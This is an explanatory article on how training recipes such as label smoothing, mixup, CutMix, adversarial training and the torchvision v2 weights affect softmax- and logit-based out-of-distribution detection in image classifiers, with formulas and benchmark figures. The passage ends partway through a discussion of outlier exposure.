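# How training choices change the quality of softmax-based novelty detection

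## What is a softmax-based novelty score, and what does training have to do with it?

Novelty detection is the task of recognising that an input belongs to none of the classes a classifier has learned. An ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of those classes. If it was trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle and receives a photograph of a house number, it returns one of the ten, sometimes with high confidence. A novelty detector lets the surrounding system abstain or pass the case to a person. The research literature mostly calls the task out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. An input is familiar, or in-distribution (ID), if it comes from the classes and the data source of the training set, and novel if its true class is not among the training classes.

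The detector that takes the least extra work reuses the trained classifier unchanged. It computes one number per input, called a post-hoc score, and uses it to rank inputs from familiar to novel. This requires no retraining and no novel examples collected beforehand, but the score depends on how the classifier was trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) uses the term training recipe for the choice of augmentations (altered copies of the training images), loss, schedule and regularisers. The same architecture, given the same images, can produce quite different scores under different recipes. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from image classifiers, with a little from text.

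### From an input to a score

A neural classifier first passes the input through many layers that end in a vector of activations, the features f. One last linear layer then turns the features into a raw number for each class, the logit. For class k, with weights wₖ and an offset bₖ, the logit is

zₖ = wₖ · f + bₖ

The softmax function converts the K logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

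These are positive and add up to one, and the classifier's answer is the class with the largest. Three common post-hoc scores use nothing beyond the logits:

- maximum softmax probability: MSP = maxₖ pₖ
- maximum logit score: MLS = maxₖ zₖ
- energy score: energy = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed MSP in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed MLS in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed the energy score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. They define energy with a minus sign and use its negative as the score. As written above, all three scores are higher for more familiar inputs.

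A small case shows how they differ. Logits of 8, 4 and 1 give an MSP of .981, an MLS of 8 and an energy score of 8.02. Subtract 4 from every logit and the MSP is still .981, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits, while MLS and energy drop to 4 and 4.02. Energy stays close to the largest logit because the largest exponential dominates the sum. The three are tied together by an identity:

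log MSP = MLS − energy

Liu and colleagues argue against MSP on the grounds that its logarithm equals MLS minus the energy score. Familiar inputs tend to score higher on both, so the subtraction cancels much of the signal. In their example, a familiar photograph and a novel house number received nearly identical MSPs of 1.0 and .99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues raised a different problem. ImageNet, the standard large image collection, has a thousand classes, and many of them look alike. When a classifier sees a dog of uncertain breed, it may split its probability among several breeds and give the image a low MSP, even though the dog is not novel.

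All three scores depend on the features only through the final layer's weights. As *CORE* (2026) points out, they therefore miss novel inputs that produce confident logits. The usual alternative is to score the features directly. For instance, the KNN score measures the distance from an input's features to those of its k-th nearest training example.

### Thresholds, AUROC and FPR95

Given a score S and a threshold λ, the system accepts an input x if S(x) ≥ λ and abstains otherwise. Novel examples are rarely available in advance, so in practice one sets λ using familiar data, for instance at the value where the system accepts 95% of familiar inputs. FPR95 is the share of novel inputs that the system also accepts at this threshold, so lower is better.

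AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores above a randomly chosen novel one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. FPR95 and AUROC can change by very different amounts. On a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes), Liu and colleagues cut the average FPR95 from 51% to 33% by replacing MSP with energy, while the average AUROC rose by only one point, from 90.9% to 91.9%.

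Readers who compare papers should check which group counts as "positive", because the choice changes FPR95 but not AUROC. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the most widely shared benchmark for this task, describes novel inputs as the positives. Under that convention, FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of novel ones.

AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so MSP can detect novel inputs even when softmax probabilities are misleading as statements of confidence, as Hendrycks and Gimpel found in 2016. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91% on random noise, but its probabilities for real digits were generally higher, and MSP separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%. With photographs of scenes as the novel inputs, the AUROC was 95% for a CIFAR-10 classifier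 and 91% for a CIFAR-100 classifier, which has a hundred classes. For text classifiers tested on topics held out of training, it was 92% and 95% on two sets of Reuters news stories but only 75% on newsgroup posts. MSP became the baseline for later scores.

### Near and far novelty

Such results depend heavily on which novel inputs the tester picks. Novel inputs are called near if they resemble the training classes and far if they don't. In the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), near inputs differ from the training data only in what they depict, while far inputs also differ plainly in style or domain. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the objects of CIFAR-100 are near, and digits, textures and scenes are far. This distinction is hard to draw for ImageNet's thousand varied classes, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the novel datasets by how hard they were to detect, which means that "near"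 on ImageNet partly reflects difficulty.

The table gives their AUROC figures, in percent, for networks trained with the standard loss (near / far).

| Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 200 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| MLS | 87.5 / 91.1 | 82.9 / 91.1 | 76.5 / 89.6 |
| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| KNN | 90.6 / 93.0 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |

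No score is best in every column. On near novelty, the three logit scores are within a point of each other. MLS and energy outperform MSP mainly on far novelty at full ImageNet scale.

Near novelty remains difficult for much stronger models. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek et al., 2026) collects 655 images that carry an ImageNet label but show something outside ImageNet's thousand classes, such as a tropical fish labeled "electric ray". No combination of classifier and detector tested in the paper achieved an FPR95 below 51%.

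### Accuracy, calibration and misclassification detection

Developers usually judge a classifier by quantities that involve familiar inputs only, and it is easy to take these for evidence about novelty.

Accuracy is the share of familiar inputs that the model labels correctly. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy: of a hundred predictions made with confidence .8, about eighty should be right. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute by sorting n predictions into M bins by confidence:

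ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, acc is their accuracy, and conf is their mean confidence. A model can have a low ECE and still rank its inputs poorly. For example, if it gives every input the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 50%.

Misclassification detection, also called selective classification, uses confidence to reject familiar inputs that the model gets wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested MSP on this task, and it did well, with AUROCs of 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. Being good at this task can interfere with novelty detection, because a low MSP may mean that an input is novel or merely hard to classify, and an operator can't tell which from the score alone. Krumpl and colleagues evaluated 56 ImageNet models, all ResNet-50s. MSP separated correctly classified familiar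 inputs from novel ones with an AUROC of about 91%, but misclassified familiar inputs from novel ones with only about 68%. For KNN, the figures were 89% and 84%.

### What cross-entropy training rewards

The standard loss for training a classifier is cross-entropy. For one training example it is

loss = −log p(correct class)

and training adjusts the weights to lower its average over the training set. Every example in that average is familiar. The loss falls when the right class gets more probability, and no term in it depends on what the network does with an input of any other kind. Nothing in the objective asks for a low score on novel inputs.

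The training loss also leaves some freedom in the scores of familiar inputs. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, note that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the loss unchanged. In their network, two parts of the training recipe, small initial weights and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), kept the final layer's weights centred on zero. Guo and colleagues observe that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the loss by raising its confidence, so the scores keep changing after the predictions have stopped changing.

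In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) reject the whole approach on these grounds. They argue that a network learns only the distinctions that help it tell its own classes apart. They trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, since training had never required the network to tell them apart. A score based on distance between features got an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

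Networks can also be overconfident on inputs far from the training data. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that, for such networks, scaling up almost any input far enough brings the probability of some class arbitrarily close to 1. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not apply directly to images.

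Cross-entropy by itself has no term that penalises confident predictions on images from outside the training classes. Hein and colleagues added such a term to the loss, using noise images. Outlier exposure does the same with real images from other classes.

Dietterich and Guyer argue that MSP works as well as it does because the network learns detectors for patterns in its training classes. A novel object activates fewer of these detectors, so the weighted sums that make up the logits are smaller. When they trained on six CIFAR-10 classes and held out the other four, an average familiar image activated about ten features above a given level, and an average novel image activated about six. On this account, novelty lowers the score only to the extent that novel objects lack familiar patterns, and Li and colleagues' dogs lacked too few of them for the score to identify the dogs as novel. The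 two papers disagree mostly about how often that happens. The AUROC figures above suggest that the score is useful for detecting far novelty but much less dependable for near novelty.

Training choices can change how well a classifier detects novelty, even when no one intends them to. In another experiment, Dietterich and Guyer treated ten CIFAR-100 classes as familiar and ten as novel. They trained one network on only the familiar classes and another on those plus the remaining eighty. They scored both networks by the largest logit among the ten familiar classes. The AUROC was 75.7% for the first network and 88.6% for the second. Results can also vary when the training recipe stays the same. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports five CIFAR-10 runs with plain cross-entropy that differed only in their random seed. The AUROC against house numbers, scored by the entropy of the softmax output,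 had a standard deviation of 3.43 points between runs, and in some runs the network labelled house numbers with high confidence.

### A worked comparison

Suppose two training recipes produce models A and B, and we test both models on the same four familiar and four novel inputs. The table lists each model's MSP for each input.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | .99, .98, .97, .90 (the last one wrong) | .94, .91, .89, .86 (all right) |
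| Novel inputs | .95, .80, .70, .60 | .92, .88, .70, .60 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 100% |
| Mean confidence on familiar inputs | .96 | .90 |
| Gap between mean confidence and accuracy | .21 | .10 |
| AUROC | 15/16 = .94 | 12/16 = .75 |

B is the better model by the usual standards. It makes no mistakes, and its confidence is closer to its accuracy. The gap between confidence and accuracy is .24 for A and .10 for B when the predictions are sorted into ten equal bins, as in ECE, so B is better calibrated regardless of how one computes the gap.

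The AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each made of one familiar and one novel input, in which the familiar input scores higher. There are sixteen such pairs here. Model A gets one wrong, scoring a familiar input .90 and a novel one .95. Model B gets four wrong: .91, .89 and .86 all fall below .92, and .86 also falls below .88. Model B also does worse with a threshold. With only four familiar inputs, accepting at least 95% of them means accepting all four, so A's threshold is .90 and accepts one of the four novel inputs, while B's is .86 and accepts two.

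B's familiar inputs score .06 lower on average than A's, and its novel inputs score about .01 higher. Accuracy and calibration reflect only the first change because they are calculated without novel inputs. These numbers are invented, but the pattern occurs in practice. Krumpl and colleagues found that training recipes that raise ImageNet accuracy above the standard baseline can make novelty detection worse.

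## Does a more accurate classifier detect novel inputs better?

A more accurate classifier tends to detect novel inputs better when the added accuracy comes from using a larger network or from giving enough training to a network that had too little, but detection often gets worse when it comes from certain techniques used in modern training. For several years, the usual view in the research literature was that higher accuracy brings better detection in general, which is broader than the evidence supports.

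### Studies that found a correlation

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that classifiers that were more accurate on familiar classes also tended to be better at detecting novel ones. They were testing a common worry that a classifier that fits its own classes very closely will be worse at noticing anything else. Open-set recognition is a field closely related to novelty detection, in which systems classify familiar inputs and reject inputs from unseen classes. Researchers measure the rejection by AUROC. Vaze and colleagues split standard image collections into familiar and novel classes. They trained on six classes of CIFAR-10 and held out four, and trained on 20 classes of TinyImageNet, a 200-class collection of small pictures, and held out 180. On each collection they trained an ordinary cross-entropy classifier, scored with MSP, and two versions of a more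 elaborate method that was then the state of the art. Across all these combinations, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was .95.

Part of that figure probably reflects differences between the datasets. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and unseen digits are easy to detect, while both tasks are hard on TinyImageNet. Pooling the two datasets would produce a positive correlation even if higher accuracy did not improve detection within either one.

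Vaze and colleagues therefore also compared networks on a single large dataset. They tested pretrained ImageNet classifiers from several families, including VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet, on categories from the larger ImageNet database outside the usual thousand. They chose a "hard" set of a thousand categories close to the training classes in ImageNet's category tree, and an "easy" set of a thousand distant ones. The correlation between accuracy and novelty detection was .88 on the hard set and .63 on the easy set. Within the ResNet family alone, it was .99 and 1.00. Four ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the novel data, gave .97. Each of these within-family correlations comes from only a handful of networks. One network that departed from the trend, a vision transformer, had been pretrained on some of the novel categories.

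Krumpl and colleagues report that Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) also found that more accurate networks tended to detect novel inputs better, across a wide variety of pretrained networks scored with MSP.

### Why accuracy might help

Vaze and colleagues give a theoretical argument based on calibration. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so given unlimited data, a network minimises it by outputting the true probabilities, which would make it perfectly calibrated. If test error is a fair guide to how close a network comes to that ideal, then more accurate networks should be better calibrated, and their low confidence should be a more reliable sign that a prediction may be wrong, including when the input comes from an unseen class.

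Higher accuracy is weak evidence of better calibration. Among the 56 ImageNet models that Krumpl and colleagues tested, the most accurate had an expected calibration error of 41%, compared with 3.6% for the model trained with the original recipe. Calibration also concerns only familiar inputs, so a well-calibrated model may still be poor at detecting novel ones.

The other argument concerns the length of the feature vector f. For a network without offsets in its last layer, the cross-entropy loss on a training image of class c is

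loss = −w_c · f + log Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · f)

If the network already ranks the right class first, making f longer widens the gaps between the logits and lowers the loss. If the network is unsure or wrong, a longer f also raises the logits of wrong classes, which increases the sum on the right, so a shorter f gives a lower loss. Vaze and colleagues checked this on a small network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes. Test images from familiar and novel classes had features of similar length at the start of training, but the features of familiar images grew much more as training went on. The length of f alone worked very well as a familiarity score.

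On this account, a stronger classifier pushes the images it recognises further from the origin and leaves uncertain images, including novel ones, near it. Vaze and colleagues preferred MLS to MSP because the softmax cancels much of the information about this distance.

The account assumes that the training target puts all the probability on one class. It fits networks trained that way, but it does not apply to every recipe that raises accuracy. Krumpl and colleagues measured average feature length in four ResNet-50s and found that the more accurate networks had shorter features. The network trained with a modern recipe was almost five points more accurate than the one trained with the original recipe, whose features were 2.9 times as long. Networks trained with mixup and CutMix, which blend pairs of training images and their labels, fell in between on both accuracy and feature length.

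There is a plainer reason for accuracy to help, and its size is easy to work out. MSP tends to confuse misclassified familiar images with novel ones, and a more accurate network has fewer of them. If a is the accuracy, then

AUROC = a · AUROC(right) + (1 − a) · AUROC(wrong)

where the two terms compare novel inputs with correctly classified and misclassified familiar inputs. With the two terms held at Krumpl and colleagues' averages for MSP, 91% and 68%, each point of accuracy adds about .23 points of AUROC. A modern recipe that gains five points of accuracy would gain a little over one point of AUROC this way. The effect is real but small, and any change in training that shifts either of the two averages by more than that will swamp it.

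### What a better recipe did on TinyImageNet

Vaze and colleagues showed that ordinary improvements in training make a simple detector perform as well as specialised methods. They started with a small network on the 20-class TinyImageNet task and changed the training recipe step by step.

| Change | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: 100 epochs, random crops, MSP | 64.3 | 68.9 |
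| MLS replaces MSP | 64.3 | 69.6 |
| 200 epochs and a smoother learning-rate schedule | 77.7 | 74.8 |
| CutOut (blanks a random patch) | 77.6 | 75.4 |
| RandAugment (random image alterations) replaces CutOut | 79.8 | 76.6 |
| 600 epochs, with restarts of the learning rate | 82.5 | 78.2 |
| Learning-rate warm-up | 82.5 | 78.4 |
| Label smoothing | 84.2 | 83.0 |
| Five networks combined | 85.3 | 84.0 |

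Accuracy and AUROC correlate at .93 across these steps. From the second row to the warm-up row, accuracy rose by 18.2 points and AUROC by 8.8, or about half a point of AUROC per point of accuracy. Label smoothing, which moves some of the target probability from the correct class to all classes equally, added only 1.7 points of accuracy but 4.6 points of AUROC, the largest AUROC gain from changing a single ingredient. The paper's main text attributes this step to longer training, but the rows before and after it both describe 600-epoch runs that differ only in label smoothing.

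That gain is hard to generalise. Vaze and colleagues chose the amount of label smoothing by accuracy on held-out familiar images. The best value was 0.9 on TinyImageNet, far above the usual 0.1, and zero on every other standard dataset in their comparison.

Earlier papers had reported an AUROC of 57.7% for the plain MSP baseline on this task, which Vaze and colleagues attribute to training the networks for just 30 epochs. Much of their improvement came from training the baseline adequately. Better training also raised the CIFAR-10 AUROC of OSRCI, an older specialised method, from 69.9% to 87.2%, so a good part of the field's apparent progress had come from differences in training. These results are strong evidence that a poorly trained classifier is a poor detector, but they don't show what happens to a network that is already well trained. Vaze and colleagues found that their trend was less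 clear at very high accuracy, and suggested that AUROC might be close to its maximum there or that the relation itself might weaken.

### Fifty-six recipes for one network

Networks from different families differ in much more than accuracy, so Krumpl and colleagues fixed the architecture and the training images and varied only the training recipe. They compared 56 ResNet-50s, which are mid-sized convolutional networks. One follows the original recipe, 15 use adversarial training, 22 differ in their augmentations, and 7 learned their features by contrastive or self-supervised methods. Another 10 follow improved recipes from two popular model libraries, and the last has random filters that stay frozen during training. None of the recipes was designed for novelty detection.

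They ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each model, including MSP, MLS, energy and KNN, and tuned those that have settings. The eight novel datasets were two near sets, three far sets, two "extreme" sets (handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing) and a set of synthetic test images like those a faulty sensor might produce. One of the near sets is the hard ImageNet set that Vaze and colleagues built.

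Averaged over detectors and datasets, AUROC rises with accuracy up to the level of the original recipe, 76.2%, and falls after that. Krumpl and colleagues measured the relation with Spearman's coefficient, which compares two orderings and runs from −1 to 1. It was .38 up to the original recipe's accuracy, −.082 beyond it, and .04 over the whole range. The same shape appeared in all four categories of novelty, and its mirror image appeared when they used FPR95. Some of the models, in order of accuracy:

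| Recipe | Accuracy (%) | Mean AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, strongest setting | 54.6 | 70.6 |
| Adversarial training, strong | 62.9 | 79.9 |
| Adversarial training, mild | 73.2 | 87.5 |
| Original recipe | 76.2 | 89.1 |
| Mixup | 77.6 | 84.1 |
| AugMix | 77.6 | 89.7 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 79.7 |
| A2 (timm library) | 79.9 | 86.7 |
| A1 (timm library) | 80.1 | 84.7 |
| A1h (timm library) | 80.2 | 75.7 |
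| v2 recipe (torchvision library) | 80.9 | 74.3 |

The rising half of this curve comes mostly from adversarial training, which alters each training image slightly, in whatever way most confuses the network, and then trains the network on the altered image. This makes the network harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images, and larger alterations reduce accuracy more. Very small alterations changed almost nothing. At a size limit of .05, the model had an accuracy of 75.6% and a mean AUROC of 88.9%, compared with 56.2% and 74.5% at a limit of 5 on the same scale. Krumpl and colleagues note that adversarial training also compresses the margins between logits, which logit-based scores rely on.

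If a single intervention harms both accuracy and detection, it will produce a positive correlation between them, but this is weak evidence that making a normal network more accurate improves its detection. Krumpl and colleagues also measured the correlation within each group of models. It was .38 for adversarially trained models and not significant for the augmentation, self-supervised and improved-recipe groups. Low accuracy does not always mean poor detection. A model trained only on images with altered textures had an accuracy of 60.2% and a mean AUROC of 84.7%, and that AUROC was almost five points higher than that of an adversarially trained model with slightly higher accuracy.

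### How large is the fall?

Krumpl and colleagues call the decline beyond the original recipe slight, and the coefficient of −.082 is close to zero. But that coefficient pools every combination of model, detector and category of novelty, and most of the variation among those combinations is unrelated to accuracy. The category of novelty accounts for about a third of the variation.

Mean AUROC declines more clearly with accuracy in the per-model averages that Krumpl and colleagues publish. Among the 26 models more accurate than the one trained with the original recipe, the rank correlation between accuracy and mean AUROC is about −.54. The 17 with accuracies up to 79% have a mean AUROC of 86.5%, 2.6 points below the original model, and the nine above 79% have a mean of 82.0%, seven points below. Only two of the other 55 models, trained with the augmentation methods AutoAugment and AugMix,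 have a higher mean AUROC than the original.

Accuracy is still a poor guide to how well any particular model detects novel inputs. The A1 and A1h recipes produce almost identical accuracy, but their mean AUROCs differ by nine points. Mixup and AugMix also match on accuracy, but their mean AUROCs differ by more than five points.

The average over 21 detectors is also a poor guide to MSP or MLS individually. For MSP the rise is steep, so low accuracy hurts it more than it hurts KNN. For MLS, Krumpl and colleagues give figures for four of the models, with iNaturalist species photographs as novel inputs. FPR95 was 31% for the original recipe, 58% for mixup, 71% for CutMix and 78% for the v2 recipe. Accuracy increases in the same order, so on this test each more accurate model was a worse detector. Some other detectors do almost as well with the other recipes as with the original, and a few get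 worse by more than MLS does.

Krumpl and colleagues found the same rise and fall whether they compared novel inputs with correctly classified or with misclassified familiar images. This suggests that the decline does not come from how detectors treat misclassified images.

### The same networks with old and new weights

The torchvision v2 network, which had the worst average among the accurate models in that study, is widely used. Torchvision, the image library of the PyTorch machine-learning framework, offers two sets of ImageNet weights for many architectures. Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025) noticed in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* that nearly all the leading results in novelty detection relied on the older v1 weights, although the v2 weights are more accurate.

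The v1 recipe uses simple augmentations such as random crops and horizontal flips. The v2 recipe adds:

- random erasing, which blanks part of an image
- TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen alteration to each image
- label smoothing
- mixup and CutMix
- longer training, for 600 epochs in the case of ResNet-50
- no weight decay on the normalisation layers
- a running average of the weights, which replaces the final weights

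For ResNet-50, switching from the v1 to the v2 weights raised accuracy from 76.18% to 80.92%. With MLS as the score, AUROC fell from 83.02% to 72.84% and FPR95 rose from 53.02% to 84.75%, averaged over near and far novelty. Xiong and colleagues point out that the drop in AUROC is larger than the improvement most new detectors achieve.

The same happened with other convolutional networks. Their MLS figures are below, in percent, as v1 → v2.

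| Network | Accuracy | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9 → 72.2 | 72.0 → 73.9 | 88.7 → 80.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2 → 80.9 | 76.5 → 69.2 | 89.6 → 76.5 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.6 → 81.2 | 78.5 → 72.1 | 89.4 → 79.3 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.5 → 81.6 | 78.7 → 66.6 | 89.0 → 68.3 |
| RegNet | 80.4 → 83.0 | 78.6 → 72.1 | 88.1 → 78.4 |

Detection of far novelty fell in all five networks, by 8 to 21 points. Detection of near novelty fell in four and improved slightly in MobileNetV2, the smallest. Xiong and colleagues say that the trend extends to transformers, but their table lists only v2 weights for those networks, so the direct comparison covers only convolutional networks.

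MSP's AUROC fell less than MLS's. With the v2 weights of ResNet-50, it was 72.5% on near novelty and 81.5% on far novelty, compared with the 76.0% and 85.2% that Zhang and colleagues measured with the v1 weights. The AUROC of the KNN score, which doesn't use the final layer, fell by less than a point on average.

### Which ingredient does the damage?

v2 differs from v1 in at least seven ways, so comparing them does not tell us which changes matter. To find out, Xiong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. They used the v1 recipe alone and with one v2 ingredient added, repeating each run with three random seeds. The table gives the mean results with MLS, in percent.

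| Recipe | Accuracy | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 86.4 | 82.9 | 91.1 |
| + label smoothing | 86.9 | 80.7 | 87.3 |
| + mixup and CutMix | 86.9 | 81.5 | 88.7 |
| + random erasing | 86.5 | 82.6 | 90.9 |
| + TrivialAugment | 87.0 | 82.4 | 91.2 |
| + changed weight decay | 86.4 | 82.6 | 91.8 |
| + weight averaging | 86.4 | 82.7 | 92.8 |
| + twice the epochs | 87.0 | 83.0 | 91.0 |
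| Full v2 | 88.1 | 78.1 | 85.8 |

Label smoothing lowered AUROC by 2.2 points on near novelty and 3.9 on far novelty. Mixup and CutMix together lowered it by 1.4 and 2.4 points, mostly because of CutMix. None of the other ingredients lowered it by more than half a point, and weight averaging raised it by 1.7 points on far novelty.

Label smoothing, TrivialAugment and doubled training each added between 0.5 and 0.7 points of accuracy, but label smoothing clearly harmed detection while the other two left it about the same. If accuracy itself drove detection, all three should have had about the same effect. Xiong and colleagues attribute the harm to the fact that label smoothing, like mixup, reduces the largest logit more for familiar inputs than for novel ones.

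The experiment has limits. The full v2 recipe lowered novelty detection performance by about five points here, roughly half the drop for ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet. Adding one ingredient at a time can also miss effects that appear only in combination. The finding that longer training is harmless comes from increasing training from 100 to 200 epochs under the plain v1 recipe, whereas the v2 ResNet-50 trained for 600 epochs with label smoothing and mixup throughout.

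The result also depends on the data. Xiong and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing and mixup each lowered AUROC by 2 to 5.5 points, TrivialAugment raised it by more than 4, and the full v2 recipe had about the same AUROC as v1. On CIFAR-100, the v2 recipe was 4 points more accurate than v1, but its AUROC on far novelty was 7 points lower.

The results for label smoothing conflict. It helped more than any other single ingredient in the TinyImageNet table, but on ImageNet-200 it harmed far-novelty detection more than any ingredient except CutMix. The experiments differ in the number of classes (20 against 200), the amount of smoothing (0.9 against 0.1), the network and the novel images, and nobody has isolated which difference matters. The ImageNet-200 setup is closer to how people use label smoothing in practice.

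### Where the earlier correlations came from

Krumpl et al. argue that the studies that found a positive correlation changed several things at once. Vaze et al. and Galil et al. compared networks that differed in architecture and in capacity, which is roughly how much a network can learn. Humblot-Renaux et al. varied datasets and architectures while testing the effect of wrongly labelled training images. Any of these differences can make accuracy and detection rise or fall together. A network with more capacity can learn richer features, which help it tell its own classes apart and plausibly also help it detect that a novel object lacks some of those features.

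The v1 figures in the table of torchvision networks illustrate this. Those networks were all trained without the v2 additions and differ mainly in design and size. From MobileNetV2 to the larger ResNets, accuracy rises from 71.9% to 78.5% and near AUROC from 72.0% to 78.7%. RegNet is another two points more accurate but detects novelty no better. Among these networks, accuracy predicts the detection of near novelty quite well, but the v2 ResNet-50 is more accurate than all of them and worse than all of them at detecting both near and far novelty.

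Even among the v1 networks, far-novelty detection barely varies with accuracy, and AUROC stays between 88% and 90%. This fits the weaker correlation that Vaze and colleagues found on their easy set.

The relationship also depends on the range of accuracy studied. Accuracy and detection improve together at the low end, which includes undertrained networks, networks trained on wrong labels and adversarially trained networks. Studies of only well-trained models can find that detection worsens as accuracy rises. Vaze and Han themselves later reported a negative correlation in large-scale tests, in a 2024 analysis with Hongjun Wang. Krumpl and colleagues interpret the positive and negative findings as coming from different parts of one curve.

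That reading is plausible, but their curve covers only one architecture. They also ran a small check on four vision transformers of the same size, trained on ImageNet with different recipes. These were more accurate than most of the ResNet-50s but no better at detecting novel inputs.

The earlier correlations are still useful for choosing between a small and a large network trained with the same recipe. In that case, one can reasonably expect the more accurate network to be at least as good at detecting near novelty. When choosing a recipe for a given network, however, accuracy is almost uninformative, and among the best-performing recipes for ResNet-50, higher accuracy goes with slightly worse detection.

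## What does label smoothing do to confidence scores?

Label smoothing slightly changes a classifier's training targets to discourage near-certain predictions. It often raises accuracy a little, but in most controlled tests it also makes novelty detection from logits or softmax probabilities worse, usually by a few points of AUROC. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* that ImageNet recipes include it so routinely that some papers never mention it. Someone who downloads a pretrained model may therefore not know that it was trained with smoothed targets.

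### The smoothed target and its ceiling

In ordinary training, the target for an image gives probability 1 to the right class and 0 to every other class. Label smoothing mixes this target with a uniform one. With K classes and smoothing strength α, the target for class k is

tₖ = (1 − α) · yₖ + α/K

where yₖ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. At the usual strength of 0.1, a ten-class network has a target of .91 for the right class and .01 for each of the others. With a thousand classes, the targets are .9001 and .0001. The loss is the cross-entropy against these targets, which splits into two parts:

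loss = (1 − α) · [−log p(correct class)] + α · [−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ]

The left part is the ordinary loss with a smaller weight, and the right part is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability.

The loss reaches its minimum when the network's probabilities equal the targets. The ratio of two softmax probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so at that minimum the right logit exceeds each of the others by

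gap = ln(t(right) / t(wrong)) = ln(1 + K(1 − α)/α)

With a smoothing strength of 0.1, the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds each wrong logit by ln 91 = 4.5 for ten classes, or ln 9,001 = 9.1 for a thousand. Plain cross-entropy has no such optimum, because its loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The table compares the two losses for one training image in a ten-class network, with all the wrong logits equal.

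| Gap between right and wrong logits | Plain loss | Smoothed loss (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | .80 | .98 |
| 4.5 | .10 | .50 |
| 10 | .0004 | .90 |

With label smoothing, a gap of 10 between the correct class's logit and the others gives almost as high a loss as a gap of 2. Training therefore widens gaps that are too small and narrows those that are too large.

A familiar image that the ten-class network fits well therefore gets an MSP near .91 instead of near 1. MLS has no strict ceiling, because the loss fixes only the differences between logits. In practice, an image's logits average close to zero, as Xia and colleagues found for a smoothed ResNet-50. With a mean of zero, a gap of 4.5 gives a largest logit of about 4.1.

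Capping confidence does not necessarily hurt detection. If smoothing shrank every image's score by the same proportion, the order of the scores and the AUROC would stay the same. Smoothing can hurt detection only if it changes the scores of familiar and novel images differently, and the loss contains no term for novel images.

### Smoothing compared with distillation

Lee and Cheon (2020) tested this directly in *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network with 2.2 million weights, for 150 epochs on each of three datasets: SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They repeated the training at a range of smoothing strengths. The novel images showed handwritten digits, clothing, scenes, TinyImageNet objects and, depending on the training set, either house numbers or CIFAR-10 objects. Most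 of these are very different from the training classes.

As Lee and Cheon increased the smoothing strength, calibration error first fell and then rose. At the strength with the lowest calibration error, accuracy was higher than without smoothing on all three datasets. AUROC for novelty detection was lower than without smoothing at every strength they tried, and it fell further as the strength grew. On SVHN and CIFAR-10 it dropped steeply once the strength passed the best value for calibration. A developer who tuned the strength on familiar data would therefore have chosen a network that scored better on accuracy and calibration but was worse at detecting novelty. Lee and Cheon show these results as curves without exact figures, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. They also don't say which score they used to compute the AUROC.

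They offer an explanation based on outlier exposure, which trains the network to give uniform probabilities to real images from other classes:

loss = cross-entropy(right class, on a familiar image) + λ · cross-entropy(uniform, on a novel image)

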